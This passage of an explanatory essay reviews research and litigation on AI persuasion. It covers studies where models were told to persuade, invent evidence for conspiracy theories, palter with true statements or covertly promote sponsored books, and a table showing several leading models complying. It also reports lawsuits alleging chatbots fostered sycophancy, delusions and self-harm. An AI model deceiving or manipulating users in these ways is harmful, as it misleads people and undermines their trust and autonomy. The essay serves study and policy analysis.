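This would all matter less if people were harder to persuade of false things, but the largest study of AI persuasion gives some reason to worry. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. UK adults rated their agreement with a statement, discussed it with a model that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The study collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. The number of people comes from a summary of the published version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*.

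The most effective instruction was to tell the model to use facts and evidence. This moved people by 10.6 points out of 100 relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, whatever their rhetorical strategy. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. That is surprisingly little given how much Burtell and Woodside worried about personalisation, although these were short conversations with strangers, not relationships built over months.

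Hackenburg and colleagues also increased persuasion by training a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the person most, and sending that one. Burtell and Woodside had anticipated this method, comparing it to having a team of speechwriters and choosing the best speech. The method raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. A persuader with little money can therefore do without a leading company's model and avoid the safeguards that come with it.

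Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Across the study, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. But when a later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness seemed to depend on the number of claims, not on whether they were false. Models pushed to produce more and more evidence may run out of good evidence. If so, a truthfulness rule would remove many false claims from political persuasion but leave most of its persuasive effect.

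### Requiring an AI to be accurate

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule on a different kind of belief. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it.

Without an instruction to be accurate, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, false claims fell from 22.8 per cent to 5.9 per cent of its claims for the conspiracy theories, and the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points. The instruction did not significantly weaken the arguments against the theories, which still lowered belief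 by 11 points.

Part of the improvement came from the model failing to promote a conspiracy theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect.

The two studies seem to conflict on how much a persuader loses by being accurate, but they cover different topics. Fact-checking classified 91 per cent of the conspiracy theories as false, so little true evidence supported them. On a question such as whether to raise taxes, both sides have true and relevant facts. A truthfulness rule should therefore help most against false factual beliefs and least in ordinary political argument, as when the virtual partner casts doubt on a candidate after a debate.

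An accuracy instruction also doesn't protect anyone if the person deploying the AI can leave it out. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four leading models of early 2026 permission to invent evidence, to test whether the models' built-in safeguards would stop them.

| Model | False claims when told to promote the theory | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 points |
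| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 points |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. The other three models nearly always complied. The test measures whether models will say false things when a deployer wants them to, not how honest they are in everyday use. Newer models have since replaced all four. Still, the results show that a developer can build a powerful model that mostly refuses to mislead people in this way, and that most of the leading developers tested had not done so as of early 2026.

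### Misleading people with true statements

The remaining 4.6 points are a problem for narrow truthfulness. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model was "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression. It could emphasise suspicious facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard model raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 11.5 points.

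The virtual partner could do the same. Suppose it truthfully tells its user that one candidate missed 40 votes in parliament last year, but does not mention that the other missed 60. Narrow truthfulness allows this because it applies to each statement separately and almost never requires an AI to volunteer information.

Broad truthfulness would forbid misleading statements, but Evans and colleagues set it aside because it is too vague to make a precise standard. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found misleading statements in 37 per cent of AI persuaders' conversations and false ones in 51 per cent. The judges who labelled the conversations agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, which supports Evans and colleagues' caution. An adjudicator would face the same difficulty, and a company's lawyers would dispute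 each decision. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for cases in which a model keeps to the facts but distorts them to serve a goal, is an early attempt to measure the problem.

Evans and colleagues proposed a partial answer called truthfulness amplification. If an AI is reliably truthful in the narrow sense, its user can ask whether a trusted third party would judge its last statement to be misleading. The AI cannot falsely say no, and refusing to answer would itself be a warning. But this only works if the user is suspicious enough to ask.

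### Using one AI to check another

Burtell and Woodside hoped that an AI trained to spot deceptive or false language could warn people when another AI used it. This looks technically promising, at least for individual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of claims, and its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84 out of a maximum of 1).

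Corrections by an AI can also reverse the effects of AI persuasion. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, argue for a conspiracy theory. They then told participants that it had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came immediately, from researchers who had the full conversation and knew that the AI had been told to mislead. Outside an experiment, the checker would need access to a private chat, and the user or the company running the chatbot would have to switch it on. Users may see no need for it, since participants rated the AI as no more biased when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. A checker that looks for false claims would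 also miss an AI that persuades people using only true claims.

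## Liability, advertising law and public education

Burtell and Woodside's fourth response is to use laws that already restrain human persuaders, mainly liability law and the rules against deceptive advertising. Bans, AI labels and accuracy checks, by contrast, need new rules or new software.

Burtell and Woodside argued that if people deceived by an AI could sue effectively, companies would be much more hesitant to deploy persuasive systems that generate false statements. No regulator would have to approve each model in advance. But they knew of no major liability case that had succeeded, and they noted that scholars had not settled whether the law should treat an AI system like an animal, a child or a corporation.

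### Lawsuits over deaths

Most of the American lawsuits since then rely on negligence or product liability. To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them real damage as a result. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must show that a defect in the product caused the injury.

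Megan Garcia brought the best-known early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with companion chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

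The ruling was important, but it only allowed the case to continue. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's account is true. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

The suits against OpenAI are still pending. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a single judge in San Francisco is handling 33 of them together. In one suit, Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son and romanticised death. He says ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts.

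OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. The families reply that choices such as putting emotional intimacy before safety are design defects. Conway's ruling supports their view but does not bind a Californian court. The European Union has settled this question in its revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive allows compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not for a changed opinion.

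OpenAI also disputes that it owed a duty in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

### Why a changed belief is harder to litigate

Some of the pending claims involve persuasion. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A man with bipolar disorder alleges in another suit that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.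 Both plaintiffs allege that a change of belief led to physical injury, which a court can compensate.

Suppose a companion chatbot spends a year turning its user against a political party. The user would struggle to show any damage, since courts do not normally treat a new opinion as an injury. Causation would be just as hard to prove, because over that year the user also read the news, argued with relatives and perhaps lost a job. Experiments can measure persuasion by comparing large groups of people who did and did not talk to an AI, but a single plaintiff has no control group. The average shift of about 10 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found does not show that any particular participant would have thought differently without the chatbot.

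The user also has to want to sue, and someone who still holds the new opinion probably thinks the chatbot was right. If the chatbot made only true statements, the user has no false statement on which to base a misrepresentation claim, and American courts protect political speech especially strongly. A class action could combine many small claims, but its members must have enough in common, and a chatbot that tailors its arguments tells each of them something different.

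Because the company often has a full transcript, plaintiffs can prove what a chatbot said much more easily than they could prove what a friend or a salesman said. The transcript doesn't make it easier to prove what the user would otherwise have believed.

### The states' case against OpenAI

Public authorities can avoid some of these problems by using consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The suits are coordinated and share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

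According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety while its products were harmful. The states also say that it falsely presented ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. In many states, an attorney general can win such a case by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead consumers, without proving that they changed any particular person's beliefs or actions.

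This makes the case easier to prove, but it also shifts attention from ChatGPT's responses to users to OpenAI's promises to customers. A company could answer that part of the case by promising less. The allegations closest to Burtell and Woodside's concerns involve sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree) and the model's imitation of human emotion. The states cite both as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependency.

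OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). No court has ruled on the eight states' claims, but companies still have reason to take such suits seriously. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also agreed to stronger safety measures for children.

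Legislatures can make enforcement even easier by banning specific conduct. Under New York's law on "unsafe" chatbot features for minors, the attorney general can sue over the feature itself. Levy reports that the penalties could include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company reorganise or sell itself under a court's protection. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it told the court that high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had contributed to its failure to generate enough cash. It owed more than $50 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company mainly blamed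 development costs.

The bankruptcy is therefore only weak evidence that liability deters companies. Lawsuits probably worsened the company's position, but an expensive product that earned too little might have failed even without them.

Liability is limited because a company can't pay more than it has. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims usually have to share what is left with other unsecured creditors. According to Law360, Character Technologies planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney, which was less than half of what the company owed. A start-up with little money also has less to lose, so it may take risks that a richer company would avoid.

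State attorneys general have tried to stop the platform's problems from passing to a new owner. Two days after the filing, a large group of them told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they were reserving their right to object, not suing.

### Puffery from a trusted assistant

Burtell and Woodside's other legal remedy is advertising law, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) largely enforces in the United States. They pointed out that the FTC does not evaluate puffery, such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers easily recognise it when it comes from an advertiser. Customers might take the same words much more seriously from a personal AI assistant they trust.

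In the paper's example of a paid recommendation, a user tells their virtual romantic partner that they are hungry and asks what to get for dinner, and the partner names a restaurant that pays for chatbot "airtime". Suppose the partner adds that the restaurant serves the best noodles in town. Few people would believe this on a billboard, but it sounds like a sincere comparison when it comes from a companion that has chatted with the user about food for a year.

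The FTC may have more room to act here than Burtell and Woodside suggest. Its 1983 policy statement on deception exempts puffery because ordinary consumers don't take it seriously, and the FTC judges a claim by how a reasonable consumer would understand it in the circumstances. If users do take an assistant's boasts seriously, the reason for the exemption no longer applies. But the FTC would still have to show that users understood the boast as a factual claim and that it was misleading, which would be hard for a boast about noodles.

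If a restaurant secretly pays a chatbot's operator to have the chatbot praise its noodles, the hidden payment is easier to challenge than the praise itself, because the FTC has long treated advertising disguised as independent advice as deceptive. The restaurant and the operator could fix this by disclosing the payment, and the chatbot could then continue to praise the noodles.

### Advertising in chatbots and the FTC's response

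Paid recommendations were hypothetical in 2023, but chatbots now carry advertisements. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, less than two years after its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". The ads are labelled and appear below the answer, and OpenAI promises that they do not influence what ChatGPT says. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which ads they see on Facebook and Instagram.

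The FTC has acted on AI several times, but none of these actions tested Burtell and Woodside's puffery example. In September 2024 it announced five cases, most of them against companies that had exaggerated what their AI could do or how much money it could make for customers. A year later it opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from them. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. The FTC's priorities can change with the government, so it may not be a dependable check on persuasive AI.

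### What happens when a chatbot promotes a product

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a case much like the paid restaurant tip. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, on the understanding that they would receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software picked one in five of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored", so about 20 per cent of people would have chosen one by chance.

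| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

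Participants named the books they thought the chatbot was promoting. The detection score is the average share of those books that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3 per cent of people noticed any bias when the chatbot persuaded openly but without labels, and 14.6 per cent did when it hid its intent.

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, which was similar for all five models. This supports keeping advertisements separate from answers, as OpenAI says it does, though people outside the company can't easily check whether commercial instructions influence a model's answers.

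The warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They may still have had an effect, because the margins of error are consistent with a reduction of about 12 points, and Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. But even a 12-point reduction would have left almost half of people choosing a sponsored book.

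Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure of intent roughly halved a chatbot's effect on political views, but it was much more specific about the chatbot's methods. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored but did not realise that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion.

The chatbots rarely relied on lies to promote sponsored books. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books, while superlatives and emotional praise, which are close to puffery, were 96 points more common. The strongest predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book, however, were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. These are only correlations, and praise was so common that the study could hardly measure its effect, but they suggest that stricter rules on puffery would miss much of the problem.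 For example, a chatbot could steer a user toward a sponsored restaurant by describing it at length and calling a competitor "fine, if you don't mind a wait", without boasting about the sponsor.

When offered $1 in place of their book, about a third of people kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot, including the one that had seen labels.

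The stakes were low, and each person shopped only once. Spending real money might make people more careful. But a real advertiser would promote books that suited the reader instead of random ones, and a companion would have had months to earn the reader's trust. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, auditing chatbots' instructions, or limiting the techniques that shopping assistants may use.

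### Public education

Burtell and Woodside conclude that individuals, as well as governments, will need to take steps against the worst effects of persuasive AI. They do not propose an educational programme or say what those steps should be.

The evidence for general AI literacy is not encouraging. *Can AI persuade us?*, a review of research on persuasive AI by Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, reports that people who are more familiar with AI are not consistently better at detecting AI-generated content. Even people who know that such content exists may judge it by its fluency and confidence. Hinds and colleagues therefore doubt that recognising AI content is enough to protect people from its influence. This evidence is indirect, because spotting AI-written text and resisting a good argument are different skills.

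Salvi and colleagues tested an advance warning more directly. Participants knew before they started that the chatbot would promote some books, and most still chose one of them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results are more encouraging, but their participants read about one chatbot's position and tactics just before talking to it. School lessons could not give students that information about every chatbot they will encounter, but they could teach students to ask who pays for a recommendation and what the chatbot has left out. Neither experiment tested whether such a habit would last or make people harder to persuade.
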